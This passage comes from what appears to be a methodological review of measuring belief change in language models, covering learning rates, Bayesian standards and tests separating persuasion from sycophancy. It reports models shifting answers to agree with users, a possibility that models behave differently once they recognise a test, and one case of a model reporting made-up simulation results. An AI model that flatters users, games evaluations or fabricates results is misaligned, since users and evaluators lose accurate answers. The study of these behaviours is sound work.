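| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The fall in this weight from the control group to a treatment group equals β₁ when everyone in the treatment group sees the same number. By this measure, the learning rates for the inflation text are 0.57 for Claude, 0.32 for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Llama. The first two are within the range for people, while Llama, which previously had the highest figure, now has the lowest. When the control group sees the population fact instead of no text, the rates drop to 0.22, 0.17 and 0.03. More than half of Claude's apparent learning therefore also occurred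 with a sentence that contained no news about inflation.

Llama's low rate does not mean that it ignored the inflation text. Its priors had so little influence on its second answers that no text could reduce that influence much further. To see whether such a model used the text, one can look at where its answers are heading. If the fitted line is posterior = *a* + *w* · prior, then answers are pulled towards

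*a*/(1 − *w*)

which is the prior that would stay unchanged. For the regression's reference group of personas, this point is 4.71% for Claude, 2.34% for GPT-4.1 and 3.52% for Llama with no text. With the inflation text, the three points are 3.25%, 2.83% and 2.83%. All three models were moving towards roughly the same number, as they should if they had read the same figures and used them.

Even a correctly calculated learning rate for the models would measure something different from the estimates for professional forecasters. Those estimates describe how quickly forecasters take in news over time in their ordinary work, while the personas read one short text and answered immediately.

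### The scaled slope

Wu, Xi and Xie call the ratio γ/β from their regression the scaled slope. It divides the change in the weight on the prior by the weight in the control group. If the weight is 0.8 without the information and 0.2 with it, γ is −0.6 and the scaled slope is −0.75, so the information removed three quarters of the prior's influence.

Dividing by β keeps random error in the measured priors from biasing the scaled slope. Suppose that this error makes up half of the variation in the measured priors. Both weights then shrink by half, to 0.4 and 0.1. The learning rate falls from the correct 0.6 to 0.3, but the scaled slope is still −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. This works only if the error affects both groups equally, as it should when the researcher measures priors before assigning the treatment.

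The ratio becomes unreliable when β is close to zero. Llama's scaled slope for the inflation text is −0.06/0.07, or about −0.86, which suggests a strong response. If β were 0.05, the same γ would give −1.2. A scaled slope also shows only that the prior lost influence, which irrelevant text can cause too. For Claude, the irrelevant population fact alone gives −0.35/0.65, or about −0.54.

#### Comparing models with people

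Wu and colleagues used the scaled slope to test whether GPT-4.1 could reproduce a large experiment on American households by Weber and colleagues. That experiment ran in ten waves between 2018 and 2023, typically with 15,000 to 20,000 people per wave. Its main finding was that people respond less to information when inflation is high, probably because they then pay more attention to inflation and learn less from the information.

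The simulated version used the same 200 personas in every wave. Their priors closely followed those of real households in a New York Federal Reserve survey but were somewhat lower. For each kind of information, the table gives the correlation between the scaled slopes and the inflation rate at the time, first for the model and then for people. The last column gives the correlation between the model's slopes and people's.

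| Information | Waves | Model and inflation | People and inflation | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past inflation | 10 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Federal Reserve's target | 7 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Federal Reserve's forecast | 6 | 0.85 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| All together | 23 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

A positive correlation with inflation means that the slopes move towards zero as inflation rises, so the model reproduced the main finding. It predicted how strongly people responded in a particular wave less well, with an overall correlation of 0.31. Wu and colleagues suggest that sampling noise in the human surveys explains both the negative result for forecasts and the model's stronger correlations with inflation.

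Some of the human results may well be noisy, since correlations over six or seven waves are very uncertain. But the model's results were not especially stable either. In later checks by Wu and colleagues, drawing 200 new personas reduced the overall correlation with inflation from 0.79 to 0.53, and switching to GPT-5.1 gave 0.59. Both are close to the human figure of 0.57. The overall correlation with people's slopes was also a little lower, at 0.22 with the new personas and 0.26 with GPT-5.1. The evidence supports the claim that models reproduce the general pattern, but gives little support to the claim that they measure it more cleanly than a survey of people.

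Correlations also ignore the size of the response. If the model's slopes were half of people's in every wave, the correlation would still be 1. In this experiment, people's slopes ran from roughly −1 to −0.2, while GPT-4.1's were generally closer to zero and some were positive, meaning the personas relied more on their priors after reading the information. A central bank that used these simulations to predict how much an announcement would move household expectations would probably underestimate the effect, even if it correctly predicted when the effect would be larger.

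Wu and colleagues also surveyed the same personas every month after the treatment. The effect of past inflation figures had halved after three months, was no longer statistically significant after six, and had disappeared within a year, which resembles the decline seen in people. But no time passes for the model between surveys, so the decline shows how GPT-4.1 simulates a household at a later date, not that the model forgets.

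### Which measure answers which question

A report of any of these measures should include the average answer in each condition, so that readers can calculate most of the other measures.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | How often will a second answer differ from the first? | The switch rate with no text, for comparison |
| Difference in shares | By how many points does the text move answers towards one side? | Repeated runs with and without the text |
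| Rescaled difference | How far do ratings move away from the model's starting side? | A control that rates the same statements twice |
| Persuasion rate | How much of the remaining distance to full agreement does the text cover? | A target answer chosen in advance, and a control share well below 100% |
| Learning rate | How far do answers move towards a supplied number, beyond any movement in the control? | Varied priors, or at least two different supplied numbers |
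| Scaled slope | What fraction of the prior's influence does the text remove? | A control group whose second answers clearly depend on their priors |

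## Comparing the shift with what the evidence warrants

An effect size measures how far a text moved the answers. A researcher also needs a standard for how far the text should have moved them to judge whether the shift was too large or too small, since strong evidence should change an answer more than a weak argument does. For factual claims, this standard usually comes from Bayes' rule.

### The warranted step

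As in the pilot scenario, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model puts the chance of an accident at the street performance at 20% and then reads a safety inspector's warning. Inspectors issue warnings before 80% of the events that end in an accident and before 20% of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the model should answer 50%. If it had started at 80%, the odds would rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and it should answer 94%.

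The first change is 30 percentage points and the second is 14, although the evidence is the same. Taking logarithms makes them equal:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Both changes are a step of log 4. A model that goes from 20% to 70% has multiplied its odds by 9.3 instead of 4. Since log 9.3 / log 4 is 1.6, it took 1.6 times the warranted step. A ratio above 1 means the model over-updated, a ratio between 0 and 1 means it under-updated, and a negative ratio means its answer moved the wrong way. The learning rate instead compares the movement with a supplied number, without establishing how far the model should have moved toward that number.

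A single such result can be misleading if the model ignores its prior. The model in the table responds to the warning as if it had started at 50%, whatever it answered before.

| Prior | Correct posterior | Posterior if the prior is ignored | Share of the warranted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 94% | 80% | 0 |

The same fault looks like over-updating in the first row and like stubbornness in the last, and in the middle row it doesn't show at all. A researcher can separate the two problems by varying both the priors and the strength of the evidence, then fitting

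log posterior odds = *a* · log prior odds + *b* · log likelihood ratio

where Bayes' rule requires *a* and *b* to be 1. Ignoring the prior lowers *a*, and overreacting to the evidence raises *b*.

### Tasks with known probabilities

The most direct standard comes from a task in which the researcher knows the probabilities. Psychologists in the 1960s drew poker chips from one of two bags and asked people which bag it was. If one bag is 80% red and the other 20% red, each red chip drawn has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the mostly red bag. This approach assumes that the subject accepts the stated numbers. When the task is to predict coin flips, it also assumes a particular prior. The usual standard for the probability of heads on the next flip, after *k* heads in *n* flips, is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which treats every possible bias as equally likely at the start. After three heads in a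 row, it gives 80%. A subject who assumes, correctly, that most coins are fair would give a much lower answer.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to seven older open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, one flip per message, and repeatedly predicted the next one. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Miscounting can't explain these errors, because the prompt included the running totals.

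The apparent overshooting may result from how the model's estimate was measured. The prompt asked for a prediction of the next flip, with "A" or "B" as the only permitted answers, and Samanta and colleagues treated the probability of the "heads" answer as the model's estimate. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best strategy is to predict heads every time, which is right for 75% of flips. Predicting heads on a random 75% of flips is right for only 62.5%. A model that had learned the bias perfectly and always gave the best answer would therefore put all its probability on heads and appear to over-update.

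The same doubt applies to their second task, in which the models were given 50 of a viewer's film ratings, inferred which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted the rating of another film. Error was measured from 0 (a perfect match with the Bayesian distribution) to 100 (no overlap). From the smallest Llama model to the largest, error fell from 61.4 to 45.4 on the viewer's type but rose from 28.1 to 53.0 on the film rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models infer more than they use, but a larger model that puts nearly all its probability on the most likely rating would produce the same numbers.

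*From Prompts to Posteriors* avoids this problem by asking for the whole probability distribution. Its test, ProteinWorld, uses invented classes of protein and gives the model the statistical distribution of each class's properties. The model chooses experiments, sees the results, and states a probability for every class. The test consisted of 40 runs of six experiments each. When five models answered without first reasoning, their probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. By the end, their probabilities for the true class were at least 30 percentage points lower than those of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

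In one published case, Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google, started with four equally likely classes and saw one measurement. It correctly ruled out two classes, but gave the other two probabilities of 64.3% and 35.7%, when the correct figures were 96.7% and 3.3%. Its odds were 1.8 to 1 when the measurement warranted 29 to 1, so it moved about 17% as far as it should have in log odds. When the model could reason before answering, it gave exactly 96.7%.

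Reasoning was not enough in a harder version, whose probabilities have no exact formula and must be simulated. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, described one it could not run, and reported made-up results. It gave 85% to a class whose correct probability was 26%. When told not to simulate, it gave 0% to two classes that should have had 16% and 26%. A zero is particularly damaging because no later evidence can raise it. With access to Python, the model wrote and ran the simulation, and its answers came within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct ones.

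Current models can therefore apply Bayes' rule very accurately when the prompt supplies every number. But these results don't show that a model can judge the strength of a political essay, because the essay doesn't include a figure for how much more likely its arguments are if its conclusion is true than if it is false.

### The model's own prior and likelihoods

When nobody knows the true likelihoods, the researcher can ask the model to estimate how probable the claim is, how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. These estimates determine what the model's posterior should be.

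In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used token probabilities to compare models' belief shifts with those the evidence warranted. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." They measured how much more probable the remark was after one author's name than after the other's, which gives the expected change in log-odds. They then measured how much the remark actually changed the log-odds between the two names. They made 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories, using models from five families with at most 15 billion parameters. None of the models had received the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

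The main measure was the correlation between expected and actual steps. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and across models it correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. But a model that always took half the warranted step would also have a perfect correlation. The slope of actual on expected steps measures how large the actual steps are relative to the expected ones, and it was below 1 in every model. In the table of selected models, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. At 0.48, the inspector's warning would move a model from 20% to 33% instead of 50%. Imran and colleagues think the difference in measures may explain why Fluri and colleagues, who measured errors in 2023, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

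Some of the shortfall may come from the method. The probability of an exact sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and random error in the expected steps flattens the slope. The flattening would be greatest if this error explained all the scatter, in which case the true slope would be the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. For the largest model in each family, that gives 0.74 to 0.93, still below 1. The correction assumes that the error is unrelated to the true step, which may not hold here, since Imran and colleagues found a lower slope when the evidence was less probable.

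This standard assumes that the model's likelihoods are accurate. Suppose a model believes that rain is four times likelier on days with accidents, when it is really only 1.1 times likelier. After reading a report of rain, the model raises its probability of an accident from 20% to 50%. This update is perfectly coherent with the model's beliefs, but the correct answer is about 22%. Comparing answers with outcomes can reveal such errors, because extra information should on average make forecasts more accurate. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) found that models' priors were often better than their posteriors.

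The same approach works over several steps. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models played Twenty Questions with 40 possible animals. The paper derived the standard for each model from that model's estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon departed from this standard. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with it for up to ten questions. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) built a similar standard for a fixed set of four hypotheses.

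### A model that dropped its prior

A much-simplified version of this standard comes from AutoDiscovery, a program that looks for scientific results that surprise a language model. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) measures the model's belief in a hypothesis by asking whether it is true, typically 30 times, before and after showing the model experimental results. In a February 2026 update, the researchers tested whether GPT-4o could combine a prior with evidence by itself. GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the probability fell to 0.51, while their formal update gave 0.74. They conclude that the model ignored its prior and relied entirely on the context.

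The 0.74 is a questionable standard. If *k*₁ of *n* answers are "true" before the evidence and *k*₂ of *n* after it, the formula for the updated belief is

(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂) / (2 + 2*n*)

which is almost the average of the two shares, here 0.96 and 0.51. The equal weights are a choice. Agarwal and colleagues have since added a setting for the weight of the evidence, and doubling it would lower the result to about 0.67. The formula can also penalise correct updating. If a model goes from 20% to 50% after the inspector's warning, as it should, the formula gives about 35%.

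If the 25 facts on each side were equally strong, they would cancel out, giving a likelihood ratio of 1, and the belief should have stayed at 0.96. By that standard, the model's error was larger than Agarwal and colleagues report, and their formal update was also wrong. But the facts may not have been equally strong. A fall from 0.96 to 0.51 would be correct if the whole set of facts were 23 times as likely when the hypothesis is false as when it is true.

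The test is also limited because it used one hypothesis and one model, GPT-4o, which is now old. A model that ignores its prior should end near 0.5 after balanced evidence, whatever that prior was, so the test also needs hypotheses with priors of 0.1 and 0.3. AutoDiscovery's standard prompt asks for a judgement "based on the available evidence from prior experiments". If the test used that wording, GPT-4o may just have been following that instruction.

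### Coherence tests that need no outside answer

Some tests require neither true likelihoods nor stated ones. The most useful for studying belief change is that a model shouldn't be able to predict the direction in which evidence will move it. If it could, it should have moved already. In the street performance example, the inspector issues a warning 32% of the time. The model's answer should be 50% with a warning and 5.9% without one, and

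0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%

which is the prior. A model that takes 1.6 times the warranted step in both directions ends at 70% or 2.6%, and its average is 24%. Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests a version of it by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Those answers contain no news, so its probabilities should not drift on average. They did drift in the early part of the sequence.

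The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either, unless the order is informative. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant over three rounds of evidence. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply. If the weak evidence still pointed towards guilt, it should have raised the probability slightly. But a juror may reasonably infer from a weak final exhibit that the prosecutor has nothing better, so a proper test requires telling the model that the order is random.

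A third requirement is that a model's estimate for a whole population match the weighted average of its estimates for the subgroups. If a model expects 30% support among residents under 40 and 50% among the rest, and the groups are equally large, it should expect 40% overall. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* found that models often fail this test, and that combining their subgroup estimates gave more accurate results than asking about the whole population directly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a related test but points out that someone can truthfully report inconsistent beliefs.

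Whether the researcher asks the questions in one conversation or in separate ones affects the result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested the three probability rules described earlier on ten forecasting scenarios each. When the questions came in separate conversations, most combinations of model and rule failed in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of all scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. A model that sees its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them. Taking the prior from a fresh copy of the model prevents anchoring, but it also means the model can't use its earlier answer to stay consistent.

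These coherence tests can reveal faulty updating, but passing them doesn't show that a model updated by the right amount. A model that answers 20% whatever it reads would pass, because its beliefs never drift or depend on the order of the evidence.

### Why studies disagree about too much and too little

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, offer the best explanation so far. They showed nine open-weight models (8 to 397 billion parameters) the results of some coin flips, then the results of 16 new ones. They used each model's response to the new flips to calculate how many observations the earlier evidence was worth to it. A Bayesian would count 64 flips as 64 observations, whether the prompt lists them one by one or gives only the totals. The table shows the range of these weights across models. The last column gives the forecast each weight implies if 32 of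 the first 64 flips and 12 of the 16 new ones are heads.

| Form of the earlier evidence | What 64 flips were worth | Implied forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 64 | 55% |
| Flips listed one by one | 20 to 53 | 56 to 61% |
| Totals only | 9 to 151 | 52 to 65% |
| Either form, after reasoning wrote out the totals | 58 to 67 | 55% |

All nine models overreacted to the new evidence when the prompt listed the flips. When it gave the totals, some overreacted and others barely shifted. Model size didn't help, since the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a prompt stated the coin's probability of heads, the effect depended on the question. No amount of new evidence changed the answer to one question about the coin, but for another question with the same correct answer, the statement carried as much weight as 54 flips.

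Whether a model overreacts or underreacts can also depend on the strength of the evidence. The models with 8 to 12 billion parameters shifted as much as a few dozen coin flips would warrant, whether the summary reported 8 flips or 64, so they gave too much weight to the small sample and too little to the large one. More generally, a model that triples its odds after any evidence takes 2.7 times the warranted step in log odds when the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a third of the warranted step when the ratio is 29.

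These differences make the conflicting results less surprising. The AutoDiscovery test combined an extreme prior with balanced evidence, so if the two sides were equally strong, any shift was too large. The ProteinWorld example had very strong evidence, so a model could easily shift too little, and its equal priors would hide any neglect of the prior. Imran and colleagues measured text predictors choosing between names, while Samanta and colleagues measured chat models choosing between letters. The number of flips per message also made a difference. For the smallest Qwen model in BayesBench, the average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten, and 18.2 with all 100 together.

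Describing a model as an over-updater or under-updater in general therefore makes little sense, but the evidence supports two narrower conclusions. Larger models are better at telling which way evidence points and which evidence is stronger, but the size of their updates is not reliably closer to correct. And when the prompt contains the necessary numbers, having the model work through them before it answers brings its update close to the correct size. Li and colleagues and *From Prompts to Posteriors* found this with quite different tasks.

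To check whether a particular shift is too large, a researcher can run a calibration task in the same format. If the treatment is a ten-round conversation, one version could be about the street performance and include an inspector's warning of stated reliability. If the model moves 1.6 times as far as that warning warrants, it probably overreacts to other evidence in that format too, though perhaps not by the same factor.

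### Questions without a correct answer

No likelihood ratio exists for most of the questions that Geng and colleagues asked. For example, researchers can't say how much more likely an essay on abortion is to exist if abortion is wrong than if it isn't. So they can't say whether GPT-5 changed too many or too few of its answers when it changed 54.7% of them after debate. They can still test whether the model treats comparable arguments alike.

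One test is whether a model responds equally to equally good arguments for and against a position. The researcher writes arguments for both sides, has people who don't know the study's purpose rate their quality, and keeps the pairs with equal ratings. An even-handed model should move about equally far in each direction, measured in log-odds. Percentage points would make the opposing argument look stronger whenever the model already leans towards support.

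As a rough illustration, GPT-5 gave conservative answers 21.6% of the time before reading, 28.8% after reading conservative texts, and 20.2% after reading progressive ones. These shifts are 0.38 and 0.08 in log-odds, so the low starting share doesn't explain the imbalance. But the calculation pools 51 questions, and nobody matched the books for quality. A model that leans progressive may also have already taken the progressive arguments into account, which would make them less informative to it.

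Mirrored evidence lets a researcher test a model's response without knowing how much a survey should shift its belief. One version of the prompt reports that 60% of 400 surveyed residents support a street performance, and the other reports that 60% oppose it. The two surveys should shift the model's belief by about the same amount in opposite directions. This works best on issues where the model has no strong expectation, because a surprising survey may deserve more attention or more suspicion than an expected one.

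Another test changes features that should make no difference. Samanta and colleagues took 100 posts in which people described a personal conflict and asked Reddit users whether they had been in the wrong. A simulated user told each story neutrally, with self-blame, or defensively. The facts were the same, so the verdict should have been too. The average error was similar for all three styles, but it could not have revealed a general shift toward guilt or innocence because it gave equal weight to posters whom Reddit users had judged guilty and those they had judged innocent. If a defensive tone lowered the probability of guilt by ten points in every case, the error would rise by ten points for the guilty, fall by ten for the innocent, and stay the same overall. Comparing the probabilities of guilt across styles would show the shift.

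The models gave a lower probability that the user was at fault when they talked with the simulated user than when they received the same facts as a plain sequence. Larger models mostly corrected this bias as the story went on, while smaller ones tended to keep favoring the user.

Researchers can also separate the factual parts of a political question, such as the chance of an accident, from the rest. If an essay changes a model's support for the performance, they can ask about accidents, noise and cost in separate copies to see whether its factual estimates changed too, and compare those estimates with the evidence in the essay. If support changes but the estimates do not, the change could come from a different weighing of values, for which Bayes' rule provides no standard.

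## Separating a change of belief from compliance

Suppose a model's support for a street performance falls by 15 points after it reads an essay against it. The essay's arguments may have changed its answer, or the model may have given the answer that the user or researcher seemed to want. A single rating can't distinguish between the two, so the researcher has to vary who is asking and what they seem to want while keeping the information the same. The shift is compliance to the extent that it would disappear under those changes.

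### Demand effects in people

A demand effect is a change in answers caused by the subject's guess about what the experimenter wants. It distorts a treatment effect only if it differs between the treated and control groups. If every subject adds five points to please the researcher, the points cancel out when the researcher subtracts the control average from the treated average. But Haaland and colleagues explain that the groups may form different guesses about what the researcher expects. Someone who has just read an essay against the performance can guess that the researcher expects support to fall, while someone who has read nothing has no such clue.

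In online surveys, demand effects often seem to be modest. For *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told participants in 11 standard tasks what the researchers hoped or expected to see. The resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which would be under three points on a 0–100 rating with a standard deviation of 20. About 19,000 people took part. Most came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, according to the World Bank blog post *more experimenter demand effects*. Haaland and colleagues cite two later studies, one on economic expectations and one in political science, that also found only moderate responses to such messages. But they warn that the effects could be larger on sensitive subjects, where people care more about pleasing the researcher.

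### Why models may respond differently

Developers train chat models to follow instructions and give highly rated answers on almost every subject. A hint about the desired answer may therefore influence a model even on questions where most people would say what they think. A model can also infer a study's purpose from its wording. A prompt that asks for a rating, supplies a one-sided essay and asks for the rating again looks like the persuasion experiments in the model's training data. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) adds that researchers usually keep human subjects unaware of a study's exact purpose, whereas a model may recognise that it is being tested and adapt.

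These possibilities involve three kinds of behaviour that need different checks:

- **Agreeing with the user (sycophancy).** The user says that the city should cancel the performance, and the model's support falls because the user holds that opinion.
- **Guessing the hypothesis (a demand effect).** Nobody states an opinion, but the model infers from the essay that the study expects support to fall, and answers accordingly.
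- **Behaving differently when tested.** The model recognises an experiment and gives a cautious 50, although nobody wants that answer.

A model could do one of these without the others. For example, it might contradict a user because it has recognised a sycophancy test.

### Putting bounds on demand

De Quidt and colleagues' method makes the hints explicit. Suppose subjects rate their support for the performance after reading either an essay in favour of it or nothing. Within each group, the researcher randomly tells some subjects that the research team expects high ratings, others that it expects low ratings, and the rest nothing. The table gives invented average ratings.

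| Group | Low rating expected | No message | High rating expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 35 | 40 | 48 |
| Treatment | 47 | 55 | 70 |

Without a message, the measured effect of the essay is 55 − 40 = 15 points. This may include demand, because subjects who received no message may still have guessed what the researcher wanted. The method assumes that the rating they would have given without guessing lies between the ratings under the two messages. That range is 35 to 48 for the control group and 47 to 70 for the treatment group, so the effect could be anywhere from 47 − 48 = −1 to 70 − 35 = 35 points.

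This requires three assumptions. Each message has to move ratings in the direction it names or leave them unchanged. The messages also have to be at least as strong as any hints already in the experiment, or the demand-free rating could lie outside the range. Finally, the messages must change only what subjects think the researcher wants. A model might take "we expect high ratings" as evidence that the performance has merits, which would make the message a second information treatment.

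The range from −1 to 35 allows for the worst case, in which demand pushed the two groups in opposite directions. A one-sided essay usually hints at what the researcher wants. If it doesn't, any hints are the same in both groups, and it makes more sense to compare subjects who received the same message. Those comparisons give 47 − 35 = 12 points and 70 − 48 = 22 points, so under that assumption the essay seems to work whichever answer subjects think is expected.

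If a model follows explicit hints closely, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. Suppose it answers about 10 when told that low ratings are expected and about 90 when told that high ratings are expected, with or without the essay. The bounds then run from −80 to 80. Comparing answers with and without the essay under the same message doesn't help either, because both differences are zero. This result shows that the model follows explicit hints, but it doesn't show that hidden hints produced the original 15 points.

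Weaker messages would narrow the bounds, but they might be weaker than the hints already in the prompt. To check, the researcher can show separate copies of the model the prompt with and without the weak message and ask what result the researcher expects. If the copies guess the stated direction more reliably with the message, it is probably strong enough. The researcher should also look for answers that move opposite to the stated direction, since a model that reads the message as an attempt at manipulation may resist it, which breaks the first assumption.

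### The same opinion from a user and from a third party

Sycophancy needs a different check, in which the content stays the same but its source changes. Comparing answers with and without the user's opinion would mix sycophancy with ordinary learning, because any opinion can be evidence. For example, if a user who knows the square well expects an accident, a model has some reason to raise its estimate.

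*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates a change of belief from compliance by comparing the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third party's. Models estimated the probability of an outcome given some evidence in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named person who believes the outcome will occur, and with a user who says "I believe" it will. The named person, whose name was drawn at random from a list of popular first names, controls for whatever information an opinion carries. The paper measures sycophancy as the additional shift in the model's estimate when the user, rather than the named person, holds the opinion.

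The questions covered how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average changes in log-odds for six models when each stated a single probability. A change of 0.40 would raise a stated probability from 50% to about 60%.

| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user | No opinion to user |
|---|---|---|---|
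| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Changing the speaker from a third party to the user had a statistically significant effect in every model, but its size varied widely. In GPT-4o-mini, about four fifths of the total shift of 0.40 also appeared with a third party, but a study that compared only the first and last conditions would attribute all of it to sycophancy. In the two small Llama models, the third party's opinion had almost no effect and the user's had a large one. Changing "believes" to "is pretty sure" doubled the total shift in Llama 3.2 3B to 1.11.

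The results show that these models respond to who holds an opinion, but it is harder to say whether the extra response is unwarranted. A user who describes a conversation may have taken part in it, and so know more than a stranger called Emma. The third party isn't a neutral control either, because a user who mentions only one person's view may seem to share it, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter version of the experiment would state how reliable each speaker is. If either speaker is right 70% of the time, whichever way the outcome goes, the opinion warrants a change of 0.85 in log-odds, and even the full 0.40 in GPT-4o-mini would be too small. If the speaker is right only 50% of the time, the opinion warrants no change.

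Atwell and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy makes models less consistent with Bayes' rule. They measured how far each model's answers were from the standard described earlier, which comes from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Across all cases, the user's opinion changed the typical error by between −0.03 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error grew in all six models when they looked only at cases in which the answer was already above the standard and the user's opinion raised it further. Selecting those cases guaranteed this result, because raising an answer that is already above the standard always increases the error. The standard also leaves out the user's opinion, so the measure counts a justified response to a well-informed user as an error whenever it moves the answer away from the standard.

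Training Llama 3.2 1B to give more consistent answers reduced its extra response to the user from 1.16 to 0.12 with one method and 0.41 with another. But its response to the third party rose from about zero to 0.66 and 0.29, so the total shift, the sum of the two, was still 0.78 and 0.70. Most of the drop in the extra response with the first method therefore came from the model responding more to the third party, rather than from it becoming harder to sway.

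Of these models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 is at all recent, and it is small. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested newer models for a subtler kind of sycophancy. They had 254 people write about risky decisions in their own lives and fill in a questionnaire on their attitude to risk. Then 29 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave advice on these dilemmas, producing 44,196 responses. If models tell people what they want to hear, risk-loving people should get riskier advice.

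Fish and colleagues found no detectable effect of this kind. Each extra point on the person's questionnaire score raised the chance of risky advice by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4. Given that uncertainty, the effect could be as large as the 5.1 points they found for the model's own score, which they counted as real. The people's scores also varied more than the models', so a typical difference between people may affect the advice at least as much as one between models. The test therefore doesn't rule out sycophancy, and it provides little evidence about users who state their opinion directly.

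A researcher can add a condition in which the same words appear in a document unconnected to the user. In the debates by Geng and colleagues, for example, each model argued directly with its opponent. A fresh copy of the model could instead read the transcript as a record of two strangers arguing and then answer the question. If its answer shifts much less, part of the original shift probably came from taking part in the conversation. That part could be sycophancy or a response to the model's own earlier statements, so the experiment also needs a version without those statements.

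### Hiding the purpose, or asking about it

In experiments with people, researchers often disguise why they are showing a text. Haaland and colleagues suggest asking respondents to proofread or summarise it, or surrounding it with irrelevant information. Researchers can likewise ask a model to proofread an essay about the street performance and then answer several questions about city life, only one of which concerns the performance. The control group should proofread a placebo text.

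A cover task such as proofreading can weaken the treatment as well as the hint about what the experimenter wants. The model may treat the essay as material to edit and give its claims little weight. If the effect falls from 15 points to 8 when the cover task is added, the drop could come from reduced demand effects or from less attention to the essay's claims. Asking separate copies of the model what the essay claimed would show whether the information is still easy to retrieve after proofreading, but not how much weight the model gave it.

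Researchers can also ask subjects what they think the study is about. Haaland and colleagues describe one experiment in which people in the same group made very different guesses, so it was unclear which way demand could have pushed the average. Another experiment used machine learning to test whether people's guesses predicted which treatment they had received. Both checks are easy to run on a language model. The researcher gives the complete prompt to a hundred fresh copies, asks each what result the researcher expects, and compares the guesses of the treated and control copies. Separate copies are better because the question would alert a model that is about to give its rating.

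If the copies can't guess the direction, a demand effect is unlikely. A correct guess is less informative, because a capable model can often work out a study's purpose when asked, even if it didn't consider that purpose when answering.

It also helps to know whether the model finds the text credible. Haaland and colleagues recommend measuring trust in the information, but caution that asking openly can itself create experimenter demand. Suppose a fresh copy of the model judges the essay's main factual claim to be almost certainly false, yet the essay lowers the model's estimate of safety by 15 points. Compliance then becomes a more likely explanation, unless other parts of the essay were convincing.

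Two standard ways to get candid answers from people have no clear equivalent for models. Researchers offer anonymity so that subjects don't worry about how they look, and tie payment to answers so that subjects lose money by trying to please the researcher. Fish and colleagues note that it is unclear whether experiments on models resemble paid or unpaid ones, because a model doesn't need money and may treat every interaction as equally real. They cite a 2025 study in which offering models tips or threatening them had no effect on their benchmark performance.

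### Follow-ups when the treatment is gone

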